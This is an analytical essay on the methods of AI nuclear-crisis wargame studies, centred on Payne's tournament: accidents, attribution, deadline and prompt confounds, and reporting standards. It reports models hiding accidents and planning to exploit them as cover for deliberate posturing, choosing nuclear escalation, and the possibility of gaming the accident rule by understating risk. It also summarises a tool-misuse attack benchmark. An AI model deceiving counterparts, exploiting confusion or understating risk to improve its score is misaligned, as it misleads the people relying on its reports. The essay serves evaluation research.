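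The agent does not fully control its exposure either. Payne assigned State A the role of aggressor, and a stubborn opponent can keep a standoff going for many turns. An early accident may also provoke the opponent and lead to more nuclear turns later. How many turns an agent spends on each rung is good evidence about its behaviour in that role against that opponent, while the number of accidents per nuclear-level turn mostly reflects the accident rate and luck.

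### When candour brings more accidents

In Payne's game, the accident rate rises with the model's own risk rating. If a crisis really is dangerous, a model that rates the risk candidly will therefore usually end up with a worse record than one that understates it. If two models each choose 850 ten times in identical positions, the one that always rates the risk as high is more than twice as likely to have an accidental all-out war as the one that always rates it as low.

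The rating is also a strange basis for the rule. Payne asks a model for it when the model forecasts its opponent's next move, and defines it as the probability of misreading. The accidents, however, represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. A leader's admission of uncertainty about what the enemy will do does not make a missile crew more likely to disobey orders.

One reason to let the rate vary is that Schelling thought accidental war becomes more likely as a crisis worsens, and a model's rating roughly indicates how bad the crisis has become. A designer could get the same effect by basing the rate on the rung each side has reached or on its forces' alert level, which would give both models in the example the same odds.

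Without a correction to the scores, a developer who picked models by their executed outcomes would tend to favour those that underrate danger. A model could also exploit the rule by rating the danger "low", which would cut its accident rate by two thirds. Researchers can correct the scores afterwards by calculating every model's ex ante risk at the same rate, such as 10%, so that a candid rating doesn't worsen a model's score.

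The rating should count as evidence of what the model knew. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then escalated to 850 on the same turn. That admission makes the choice harder to excuse as an oversight, though it should not make an accident more likely.

### What the agent could foresee

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises several psychological theories of blame, in which a person can cause harm without being responsible for it, or be responsible without being blameworthy. Judgments also depend on what the person knew, intended and could control. Judgments of an agent in a crisis game therefore depend heavily on what information about accidents its prompts contained.

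Payne's paper doesn't say whether the models were told the rule or its odds in advance. The game notified a model of an accident only after raising that model's own action. The notice revealed that accidents could happen, but not necessarily how often. The Standoff scenario included a warning that "any miscalculation could lead to catastrophic consequences", but it gave no rate.

If an agent knows the odds and chooses 850, it is responsible for the whole risk of 2*p*/3. If it knows only that accidents happen, we can fault it for taking a serious risk without holding it to the exact figure. If it was told nothing about accidents, it should still expect some, because histories of the Cold War describe many. But those histories contain no accidental nuclear attack, so they would not lead it to expect a 5% to 15% chance each turn that an order becomes an action up to three rungs worse.

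An agent can foresee some accidents more easily than others, even without knowing the odds. When GPT-5.2 chose 950, it was preparing a strategic strike, and anyone doing that can foresee that the strike might be launched by accident. When it chose 725, it wrote that its strikes would avoid population centres. It had much less reason to expect an accident to turn them into an attack on the capital, so more of the blame for that war belongs to the accident rule.

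A researcher can test how much the missing information mattered by running the same position with and without the odds in the prompt. Suppose a model chooses 850 without the odds, but 350 when the prompt says that the threat has up to a one in ten chance of becoming an all-out attack. Its original choice then reflected ignorance of the rule more than willingness to take the risk. If the model still chooses 850 with the odds in the prompt, it has accepted that risk.

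## How agents behave after an accident

Once an agent has chosen a nuclear-level action, it can't prevent a programmed accident, which is environment noise. But it chooses how to respond, and that choice is part of its policy. Because the program triggers accidents at random, a researcher can use them to test how an agent handles a mistake.

Suppose a model signals and chooses 350, a nuclear threat, and an accident raises the action to 575, a nuclear strike on a homeland base. Four things are worth recording over the next few turns:

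- disclosure, or whether the model tells its opponent that it did not intend the strike (false claims of an accident count too, since a model that pleads accident after every strike is not being honest)
- correction, or whether it returns to 350 or lower instead of carrying on from 575
- exploitation, or whether it uses the fear the strike caused, for example to demand more
- the opponent's response, or whether it retaliates and whether it stops once the first model has corrected itself

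### Silence after accidents

After each accident in Payne's tournament, the program prompted the affected model to consider telling its opponent. According to Payne, no model explicitly did so in any of the 46 cases.

Several models considered taking advantage of the confusion instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident "provides a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that an accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini, playing against itself, planned to use its new reputation for recklessness to secure the territory it had gained. In another game, though, Claude worried that its accident had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose.

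These are plans. Payne doesn't report how common they were or whether the models' next moves followed them, but the public logs should show both.

The 46 silences are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two of the accidents came on the last turn of a game, and silences within the same game are not independent. Counting by game leaves at most 18 observations, which are compatible with a true disclosure rate of up to about one game in five. Disclosure was clearly rare in this tournament, but the results can't show that these models never disclose.

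The timing made an apology less useful. Both sides move at once and see each other's statements only on the following turn. A model that has an accident on turn 6 can apologise on turn 7, but its opponent reads the apology on turn 8, after making its own turn 7 move. An apology therefore can't prevent the first retaliation. (Another passage in the paper describes signals as a channel within the turn, so the code should settle this.)

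The scoring discouraged honesty even more. Payne describes territory as a contest in which "one side's gain is the other's loss", so a model playing to win has little reason to reassure its opponent. People respond to such incentives too. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let participants state their intended action in a repeated game with random errors. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when they were lower. A fair test of disclosure would therefore include a version of the crisis in which both sides lose heavily from a nuclear war.

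### Were opponents wrong to assume intent?

Payne reports that opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression, and calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. But assuming intent is an error only if the evidence suggested an accident, and the evidence in this tournament mostly did not.

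Claude's actions exceeded its signals in about 70% of mid-level cases, those between 200 and 500 on the ladder. The accident rate is at most 15%. If 15 of every 100 mid-level actions were accidents, and all 15 were among the 70 that exceeded their signals, the other 55 would be deliberate. An opponent that always assumed intent would be right about 55 of those 70 actions, or roughly four in five.

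That figure probably somewhat overstates how often the opponents were right to assume intent. Accidents move actions from lower rungs into the middle of the ladder, so they can make up more than 15% of the actions there. Across all three models, as many as 46 of about 105 broken signals could have been accidents. In that case, assuming intent would be right only 56% of the time, though still more often than assuming an accident.

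Neither of Payne's two examples clearly shows an error. After one accident, Gemini wrote that Claude had escalated beyond its stated intent "in four of the last five turns". Even at the highest accident rate, a model that always chose the action it had stated would exceed it in at least four of five turns only 0.2% of the time, so Gemini was right to treat this as a pattern. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote of "a consistent escalation bias with low reliability of immediate signaling". That description would also fit an honest opponent that had many accidents, because accidents in this game only make actions more severe.

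The program also encouraged the mistake. It listed accidents as choices, could mark them as major escalations beyond the signal, and kept a record of betrayals headed "significant past deceptions". A model could therefore conclude that its opponent had deceived it by taking its briefing at face value.

The models may also not have known that accidents could happen until they had one themselves. The defending side faced 34 accidents and had only 12 of its own, so in many games it may have had little reason to suspect an accident.

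An opponent that knows the odds can do better than always assuming intent if it considers how often the other side deliberately acts against its signals. The table assumes a 10% accident rate that is unrelated to the other side's plans.

| How often the sender exceeds its signals on purpose | Chance that a given broken signal was purely accidental |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 5% | 66% |
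| 1% | 91% |

Payne's charge would therefore be strongest against a model that saw deliberate aggression in an opponent whose actions had usually matched its signals. GPT-5.2 would be the best opponent to study, since its actions exceeded its signals only 10% of the time, accidents included. A researcher could tell the models the accident odds, ask them each turn how likely it is that the opponent's last action was unintended, and compare their answers with how often those actions were unintended.

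### How one accident spreads

If the program calculates territory and military losses before it resolves accidents, as Payne describes, an accident changes neither on the turn when it happens and affects the game almost entirely through what the two sides read afterwards. The exception is an accidental strike at 450 or above, which also lets later threats at 850 and 950 gain their full territory.

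Suppose that on turn 6 Alpha signals and chooses 175, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and an accident raises this to a nuclear strike at 450. On turn 7 Beta reads that Alpha did something far worse than it signaled. This entry stays in Beta's five-turn history until turn 11. The separate record of the betrayal fades by about 15% a turn, to 85% of its original strength on turn 7, 44% on turn 11 and 20% on turn 16.

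Those percentages are only printed next to the event. They don't force a language model to give a betrayal marked 44% exactly 44% of its full weight, so the accident's actual influence may fade faster than the percentages do, more slowly, or not at all.

If Beta strikes back on turn 7, Alpha reads on turn 8 that Beta chose a nuclear strike. Alpha knows its own action was a mistake, but it may still retaliate. Each further turn at the nuclear level brings another chance of an accident on either side. By turn 10, both sides may have a record of betrayals and be striking each other deliberately, even though a random draw started the exchange.

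### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Game theorists have studied the same chain of events in a much simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Under a common scoring system, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the noisy version, a player's move sometimes changes at random.

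The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, but it handles mistakes badly. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and D\* means an accidental defection. Player A's move comes first in each pair.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play tit-for-tat | D\*, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| B forgives the defection | D\*, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
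| A accepts B's retaliation | D\*, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |

In the first row, the players take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts the cycle. If mistakes can change either move into the other, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in only half of their moves in the long run, however rare the mistakes are.

Accidents do more damage when they can only escalate, as in Payne's game. A second accident during the feud makes both players defect in the same round, and each then copies the other's defection forever. If 10% of cooperative moves turn into defections, two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating reach this point after about 15 rounds on average.

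In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared several remedies. Generous tit-for-tat lets some defections go unpunished, as B does in the second row. Contrite tit-for-tat, which A follows in the third row, doesn't retaliate when punished for its own mistake. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, but that contrition restores cooperation even more effectively against players who have.

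Occasional forgiveness may not end retaliation soon enough in a short crisis. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) included a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives 10% of defections. Between two such players, one accidental defection leads to nine retaliations on average, which would fill most of a 12-turn game. If they forgave a third of defections, the average would be two.

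Contrition requires a player to know that its own move was a mistake. Payne's program gave that information only to the model that had the accident, so that model was best placed to stop the feud. It could have done so without saying anything, by choosing a lower rung and accepting one retaliation. It would have lost territory, though, and a model that was already far behind might have lost the game as a result.

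### Language models in games with errors

A few experiments have tested how language models respond to unintended moves. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the program reversed 10% of moves. The prompt stated that either player could occasionally take an unintended action, whereas Payne's opponents may not have had information about this risk.

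In one game without messages, two agents with no special instructions cooperated until one defected on purpose in round 6. They then retaliated out of step, as in the first row of the table, and settled into permanent mutual defection by round 20. With messages, such agents' chance of returning to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9% to 22%.

In a game where agents could exchange messages, both agents defected for two rounds. One then wrote, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward", and both cooperated in the next round. The agent proposed cooperation without mentioning a mistake, though Tirapongprasert and colleagues treat the message as a way of flagging one. Proposing what to do next may help more than explaining what went wrong.

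The experiment also shows why an opponent might ignore an honest apology. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the two-player game, deception lowered their earnings because their victims stopped cooperating. A deceptive agent earned 1.69 points a round against an agent without special instructions, while two agents without such instructions earned 2.33 each. But in a four-player game with a shared resource, messages doubled a lone deceiver's earnings from 3.92 to 7.87 points a round, because the others could not exclude it. Crisis games with many states may therefore reward false excuses more than games with two.

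*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested how agents react when an opponent suddenly stops cooperating. The agents, which ran on Gemini Pro, chose bids or production levels in simulated markets. The researchers estimated the agents' concern for joint welfare from their moves and reasoning, and found that it fell almost to zero as soon as the opponent stopped cooperating. The pressure to punish eased when the opponent corrected itself. At least one of the prompts told agents to punish exploitation, so some of the retaliation may have been obedience to the prompt. The agents also stopped punishing in the final round, when punishment could no longer influence anyone. Researchers should therefore compare accidents only with other turns equally close to the deadline.

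### Estimating the effect of an accident

A model's actions after an accident don't by themselves show how it responds to accidents, because it might have acted the same way without one. Models also behave erratically when there are no accidents. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) matched each model's play in a repeated game to the simple rule it most resembled, and found that the models departed from that rule in 7% to 21% of rounds.

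Comparing all accident turns with all other turns would also be misleading, because the accident rate in Payne's game rises with the model's own risk rating. Suppose that accidents have no effect on later play. A model makes 100 nuclear-level choices in tense positions, where it rates the risk high and its next action averages 500, and another 100 in calmer positions, where it rates the risk low and its next action averages 200. It will have about 15 accidents in the tense positions and five in the calmer ones. Its next action will average 425 after an accident and 342 otherwise, because most of the accidents happen in tense positions.

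Researchers can solve this by comparing turns with the same risk rating. Within each rating, chance alone decides which turns have an accident, so if agents consistently behave differently after accidents, the accidents must be the cause. Grouping turns by the chosen rung as well makes the comparison more precise, because accidents have more serious results from some rungs than from others. Before using this method on Payne's logs, a researcher should check the accident rates in the code, because 46 accidents is more than the stated rates would normally produce.

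The tournament is only big enough to detect large effects. At most 44 accidents were followed by another turn, compared with about 224 other nuclear-level actions. If the standard deviation of next actions is 250 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on the estimated effect would be about 80 points either way. Splitting the data by model would make it much wider.

Forking the game gives more precise results than ordinary play. The researcher saves the game after a model has chosen a nuclear-level action, then continues it many times with an accident and many times without one. All the continuations share the same history, so the researcher doesn't need to group turns. If accidents occur at a 10% rate, a hundred such turns in ordinary play would include only about ten accidents, while forking them provides a hundred comparisons.

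A third branch could show the opponent both the chosen and the executed action. In the ordinary game, the opponent can't tell an accidental strike from a deliberate one, so its retaliation shows how it responds to surprise attacks, not to accidents. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) reports a similar comparison with people. Players who could see each other's intentions cooperated about as much as players in games without errors. If the models retaliated less in the third branch, the difference would measure how much retaliation the ambiguity adds.

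### When the accident ends the game

A model can't respond to an accident that ends the game, and leaving those cases out can bias the results. Suppose a model has 100 accidents in tense positions, after which its next action would average 600, and 100 in calm positions, after which it would average 200. The average across all 200 would be 400. If the accidents end half of the tense games, the remaining actions average 333, and accidents appear to make the model escalate less.

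This bias is probably small in Payne's tournament if the program does move territory before it resolves accidents, because accidents would then rarely decide whether a game ends. It could be serious in games that end at all-out war. Designers can avoid it by capping accidents one rung below war. A researcher who has only the logs can limit the comparison to choices from which no accident could have ended the game, but would then learn nothing about how the model responds to accidents on the highest rungs.

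## Rules, prompts and run settings that look like disposition

Even without accidents, the results of an escalation game depend on more than the agent. Objectives, deadlines, scoring rules and prompt wording add no chance if they stay the same across runs, but they can push every run in the same direction. A researcher who never varies them may mistake their effect for the model's own readiness to escalate.

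### Three games about a border dispute

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its terms, and the game turned nuclear.

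They suggest that escalation in these games depends on the objectives, not the model's disposition, but admit that a few runs of each version can't establish this. Their setup also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players began without assigned goals and described moves in their own words instead of picking from a menu. Either difference could explain why the first two versions stayed peaceful when nearly all of Payne's games did not.

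The change between their second and third versions is more informative because they mention no change in the format of moves. The objective is therefore the most likely cause, but luck could also have contributed. If each version were run three times, and war broke out in all three runs of one and none of the other, chance would produce a split that uneven 10% of the time.

League and Dawson propose a better test that uses one fixed model version, one scenario and a few hundred runs. Half the runs would assign a goal and half would not. Within each half, players would choose moves from a menu in some runs and write their own in the others. If only the goal matters, war should be common in runs with an assigned goal and rare in runs without one, whether or not players use a menu.

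Repeating a single version would not help. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight.

### Training text or the rules of the game

Panda and Reddie think the source is the models' training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy explore threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but stress how uncertain any reasoning about models' motives is.

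Both explanations could be right. A model's training text is the same in every game it plays, so it can't by itself explain why the same model avoids war in one version and starts one in another. But it could explain why a model told to win a dispute turns to nuclear weapons rather than a blockade or a lawsuit. League and Dawson's proposed experiment would measure the effect of the objective but not of the training text. Measuring the effect of the text would require training otherwise similar models on different text.

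I also think League and Dawson draw too sharp a line between objectives and disposition. How a model responds to an objective is part of its policy. If, when told to win, one model launches nuclear weapons and another looks for a settlement, they have different dispositions, even if both are peaceful when given no goal.

The rules of Payne's nuclear crisis game also encourage escalation. The side that takes the harsher action gains territory, so a model that makes a concession while its opponent attacks loses territory. In one game GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric". Payne suggests that training may explain why no model ever made a concession, but the scoring is at least as plausible an explanation.

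The scoring can't explain why models behaved differently under the same rules. In the Alliance scenario, the highest action was 850 when Claude played Gemini, 575 when GPT-5.2 played Claude, and 125 when GPT-5.2 played itself. Each pairing played only one game, but the gaps are large.

### GPT-5.2 and the deadlines

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 did much better in games with a deadline. Leaving out games against itself, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of eight (75%) with a deadline. Claude's win rate fell from 100% in open-ended games to 33% with a deadline.

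For GPT-5.2, chance would produce a difference in wins that large about 6% of the time. Its actions are stronger evidence. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above, the range that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, in all eight entries with a deadline but only one of the six without one. If the entries were independent, chance would produce that split about 0.3% of the time.

Something about the deadline games clearly mattered, but it may not have been the deadline, because Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios that also described the stakes differently. The last column of the table replaces GPT-5.2's two accidental all-out wars with the actions it chose.

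| Scenario | Announced deadline | What the prompt says is at stake | GPT-5.2's highest action in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies may defect | 125 to 250 |
| Power Transition | None | Global standing | 175 to 450 |
| Resource | 15 turns | Mineral deposits, winner takes all | 450 and 725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | A major strategic defeat | 850 and 950 |
| Regime Survival | 20 turns | The state's destruction, so "all options must be considered" | 725 and 725 |
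| First Strike Fear | 15 turns | Annihilation for the side that hesitates | 950 and 950 |

In the First Strike Fear prompt, success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that prepares a nuclear strike under this prompt may only be following the scenario.

The timing of GPT-5.2's actions helps separate the two explanations, because the description of the stakes stays the same throughout a game while the deadline gets closer. In one Regime Survival game, GPT-5.2 turned to nuclear strikes only on turn 19, one turn before the deadline. On the last turn of a Resource game, it justified a nuclear strike by writing that there was "no future turn to recover". Both cases suggest the deadline mattered. But in First Strike Fear, GPT-5.2 chose 950 on turn 5 of 15, long before the deadline. The prompt, or the all-out attack Gemini had probably just launched, explains that choice better.

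Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of scenario content, but still calls time pressure a critical variable. According to the paper's description of the tournament, the models played no scenario both with and without a deadline. Some passages suggest otherwise. One describes GPT-5.2 de-escalating in First Strike Fear during earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, and a footnote quotes turn 40 of a Resource game, although that scenario had a limit of 15 turns. If such games exist, Payne should report them separately, because they would allow a comparison of the same scenario with and without its deadline.

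A new study could run every scenario with and without its deadline and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. It could also enforce a deadline without announcing it. The deadline would then change when the game stops, and therefore sometimes who wins, but it couldn't influence the model's choices as an announced deadline can. The effect of the cutoff itself was probably small in Payne's tournament, because 11 of the 12 deadline games ended in a knockout.

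### Fifty words in the prompt

A researcher can change how much a model escalates by adding a sentence or two to its instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They used only the scenario with no triggering event and ran each version ten times. The original prompt had about 1,800 words, and each addition had fewer than 50.

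| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for thoughts on de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, but this was a small change because the original prompt had produced only about six across its ten games.

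Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion because it comes from one model in one calm scenario. The game also did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so an agent could have earned a good score by giving up on them. But the experiment does show that a single escalation score cannot describe Mistral-7B, which scored 6.37 or 2.76 depending on one request in a long prompt.

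Prompts can also increase escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a test about sovereignty over Greenland, a prompt that primed models for coercion raised the escalation rate from 10.7% to 28.6%. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary by Leo Keay, describes simulations in which the model was instructed to weigh escalation against restraint. When nuclear weapons appeared, their use was usually limited, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay also gave the model selected doctrine and historical cases, and used different scenarios from Payne's, so the instruction may not explain why their results differed.

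### Details that nobody meant to test

The order of a list can affect a model's choices, though most readers would expect this only of things like a deadline or an objective. List order is an example of incidental state, meaning details of a run that no claim about the agent mentions. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, by Abdelmonaim Bounite and Zangir Iklassov, calls such details "content-free state" and shows that they can change a large share of results.

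The main example is a benchmark of 400 cases in which an attacker tries to trick an AI agent into using a harmful tool. The benchmark is written in Python, which generates a random number, the hash seed, each time a program starts. The seed affects the order in which Python lists the members of an unordered collection, so in this benchmark it determined whether the agent saw the attacker's tool first or last.

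Bounite and Iklassov ran the agents on a server set up to give identical answers to identical requests. Every verdict stayed the same when they reused the hash seed, but changing the seed changed up to 17% of one agent's verdicts. The overall rate of successful attacks moved by at most 5 points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

The comparisons also show that the seed affected the verdict by changing the tool order. The verdict never changed in the 5,439 comparisons where two different seeds happened to produce the same order. All 1,313 changed verdicts came from the 15,331 comparisons where the order differed.

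Model judges had a similar weakness. Seven judges each reviewed 98 actions that an agent had proposed and decided whether to allow each one, block it or refer it to the user. When the researchers presented the same evidence in different orders, six of the judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions. The seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Repeating the request in the same order changed at most about 4% of any judge's decisions. A model umpire that reads both sides' moves in a crisis game could be just as sensitive to which side's moves come first.

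### The five steps of TARE

Bounite and Iklassov propose a procedure called TARE (Testing Attribution of Reported Effects). They built it for security tests, but a researcher could apply the same steps to an escalation game.

1. Declare. The researcher lists every detail of the run that the claim does not mention. In a crisis game, these might include the order of the action menu and which state appears first in the prompt.
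2. Strip. The researcher removes what can be removed. Some order must appear on the screen, so TARE shuffles the items separately for each case, using a secret key that the researcher draws at random and records. It also marks failed runs as inconclusive instead of counting them as a result.
3. Measure. The researcher runs each system again with one detail changed and counts the share of verdicts that differ. An exact repeat shows how many would differ anyway.
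4. Attribute. The researcher credits a difference to the systems under test only if it is larger than the two systems' shares of changed verdicts added together. The difference must pass this test in both sets of runs.
5. Report. The researcher publishes the declared details, the seeds and keys, and the size of their influence.

The attribution rule covers the worst case. If *I*ₐ and *I*ᵦ are the shares of verdicts that changed for systems A and B, and Δ is the difference between their overall rates, the rule requires

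|Δ| > *I*ₐ + *I*ᵦ

Each changed verdict in a set of 400 moves a system's rate by 1/400. If all the changes had gone against the reported effect, they could have reduced the difference by at most *I*ₐ + *I*ᵦ, so a larger difference would keep its sign.

One defence in the benchmark repeats the user's task after each tool result. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it reduced the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one hash seed and 1.8 under another. Changing the seed altered 59 of 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the margin is (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 points, far more than either reduction. A second defence, which adds a warning to the task, lowered the same model's rate by 23.0 and 21.2 points. It passed because both reductions exceeded its margin of 20.2 points.

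A defence that fails the test may still have an effect. Bounite and Iklassov ran the agent with and without the first defence under the same eight new random tool orders, and the defence lowered the rate every time, by 4.8 points on average. Averaging over random orders detects small effects better than the worst-case rule does. The worst-case rule is more useful when someone may have picked a convenient order, or when a fixed order shifts most cases in the same direction.

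Escalation games need a further adjustment because their agents usually choose at random. Two identical runs of a model with a 40% launch rate, like Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Touchent's test, would differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). If a researcher compared two such models using single runs, the margin would be about 96 points, and almost no difference could exceed it. The researcher should instead run each position many times under each menu order and compare launch rates. Even with 100 runs per position and order, chance alone would add about 5.5 points per model to the margin.

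### Reproducible but not attributable

Fixing a seed makes a result reproducible, which helps in finding errors, but it doesn't show how different the result would have been with another seed. When Bounite and Iklassov sorted the tool list by name, attacks on two agents succeeded at rates 12.6 points apart in normal order and 0.4 points apart in reverse order. Both results are exactly reproducible, but the first suggests that Llama-3.1-8B is much easier to attack and the second that the agents are equally safe.

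This happened because the attackers' tools all had names starting with capital letters, which a computer sorts before lower-case ones, and some agents favoured the first tool on the list. A crisis game could have the same flaw if its menu always listed options in order from surrender to nuclear war. A model that favours the last option would look aggressive in every run, and paired runs would not reveal the problem, because both agents would see the same menu.

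Errors can also be reproducible. In four runs of the benchmark, a formatting fault caused the models' software to reject all 400 requests. The benchmark counted the rejections as failed attacks and reported a perfect security record for agents that had never received a request. Similarly, if a crisis game treats an unreadable answer as "take no action", a model that often breaks the required format will seem peaceful.

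Even an improvement traced to the right cause may not be the one a researcher wanted. The warning that passed the test with Llama-3.1-8B also passed with two other agents. Across the three agents, 35% to 69% of the attacks that the warning stopped ended with the agent using no tools. If a new prompt lowers an escalation score, the researcher should check whether the agent is still pursuing its aims.

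### How to state a disposition

Payne's results partly support calling GPT-5.2 a hawk and partly support calling it restrained. It is more accurate to say that in a game between two nuclear rivals, with a menu of 30 actions and territory as the measure of victory, GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in all eight entries from four scenarios with deadlines, and in one of six entries from scenarios without them. Stating the result this way lets readers see what Payne tested without implying that the deadlines caused the difference.

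Researchers should report results separately for each objective and deadline condition, because objectives and deadlines give an agent a reason to act differently. An average over GPT-5.2's games with and without deadlines would not describe its behaviour in either condition. The order of a menu gives an agent no such reason, so researchers should randomise it, as Jensen and colleagues did, and average the results.

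Prompt wording is harder to classify. If two prompts mean the same thing, a stable disposition should produce similar choices under both, and a large gap is a finding about the model. But a request to think about de-escalation gives the agent information about what its user wants. Elbaum and Panter's results with and without that request therefore describe how Mistral-7B behaves under two instructions, and a researcher should report both.

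Researchers should also limit their claims to the conditions they tested. League and Dawson report that in their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever was happening in the game. They suspect that the model was reciting history rather than showing a disposition to attack. To claim a general readiness to invade, a researcher would need to see the same behaviour with invented countries and dates. Similarly, Payne's tournament does not show how GPT-5.2 would advise a government that wanted to end a crisis and asked for advice in free text, because Payne tested neither that objective nor that format.

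## A proposed reporting standard for evaluations with chance

Payne could have prevented most of the confusion about the tournament's accidents without running another game, by printing the chosen actions next to the executed ones. None of the main guidelines for simulation studies or AI tests specifically requires this.

### What existing guidelines cover

In 2006, Volker Grimm and other ecologists published one of the best-known guidelines for simulations, ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). It is a standard way to describe agent-based models, in which many individuals, such as animals or households, each follow rules. Modellers who use ODD list the processes that involve random numbers and explain why. Those who use STRESS (Strengthening the Reporting of Empirical Simulation Studies), a 2019 checklist by Thomas Monks and colleagues, also report how they generated their random numbers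 and how they allowed for random variation, for example by repeating runs.

A researcher could follow both guidelines and still publish only executed actions. In most of the models the guidelines cover, the researcher wrote the rules that individuals follow, so there is no need to infer their dispositions from what happened to them. In an escalation simulation, the study is meant to measure the agent's policy, which is unknown.

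Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 for tests in which AI agents carry out tasks. Its users check that a task really requires the skill in question, that the scoring recognises real success, and that the write-up discloses known flaws and statistical uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues found, for example, that τ-bench, a customer-service test, counted empty replies as successes. The checklist is good for catching false passes like these, but it was not designed to separate an agent's choices from random events that the test deliberately introduces.

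Official guidance on statistics has a similar gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft lists two sources of variation in a score: the random sampling of a model's answers and the selection of test questions. A programmed accident fits neither, although the draft also warns that an analysis may not account for "task environmental conditions".

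NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes a document called AI 800-3, describes a method that splits the variance in scores into differences between questions and differences within the same question. NIST interprets the second part as inconsistency in the model's performance, which can be wrong in a game with accidents. The toy-game agent Reckless makes the same choice every time, but its results would look inconsistent because 10% of its games end in war.

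The UK and the US also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that issued joint guidance in July 2026. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends repeated trials, intervals, and full logs of what the model and any AI judge read and wrote. It doesn't cover tests of agents or tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and an escalation simulation is both.

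### The twelve items

The proposed standard adds what these guidelines leave out. Each item has an example from an invented study in which two agents, Bold and Cautious, each played 400 toy games. Bold picks rung 2 or 3 at random, and Cautious always picks rung 2. An accident adds one rung 10% of the time, and rung 4 is war.

1. Describe every chance mechanic. Researchers should state what triggers it, how likely it is, how large its effects are and in which direction, and which players know about it. Readers need the odds to work out how much of a result the rule could have produced. They also need to know what the agents knew, because an agent can't weigh a risk that nobody has mentioned.

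> An accident raises the chosen action by one rung with probability 0.1 and never lowers it. We did not tell the agents about this rule.

2. Log the chosen action, the random draw and the executed action in separate fields. Otherwise accidents look like the agent's choices. The log should include the random number itself, so that a replay can reuse it.

   > Game 17: chose rung 3. Draw 0.062, below 0.1, so an accident. Executed rung 4.

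3. Give every headline rate for both chosen and executed actions, with intervals. Both rates belong in the abstract and the press release, since many readers see nothing else. Researchers should also state whether a rate counts games, players or turns.

> Bold reached war in 21 of 400 games (5%, 95% interval 3% to 8%) and chose it in none (0%, interval 0% to 1%).

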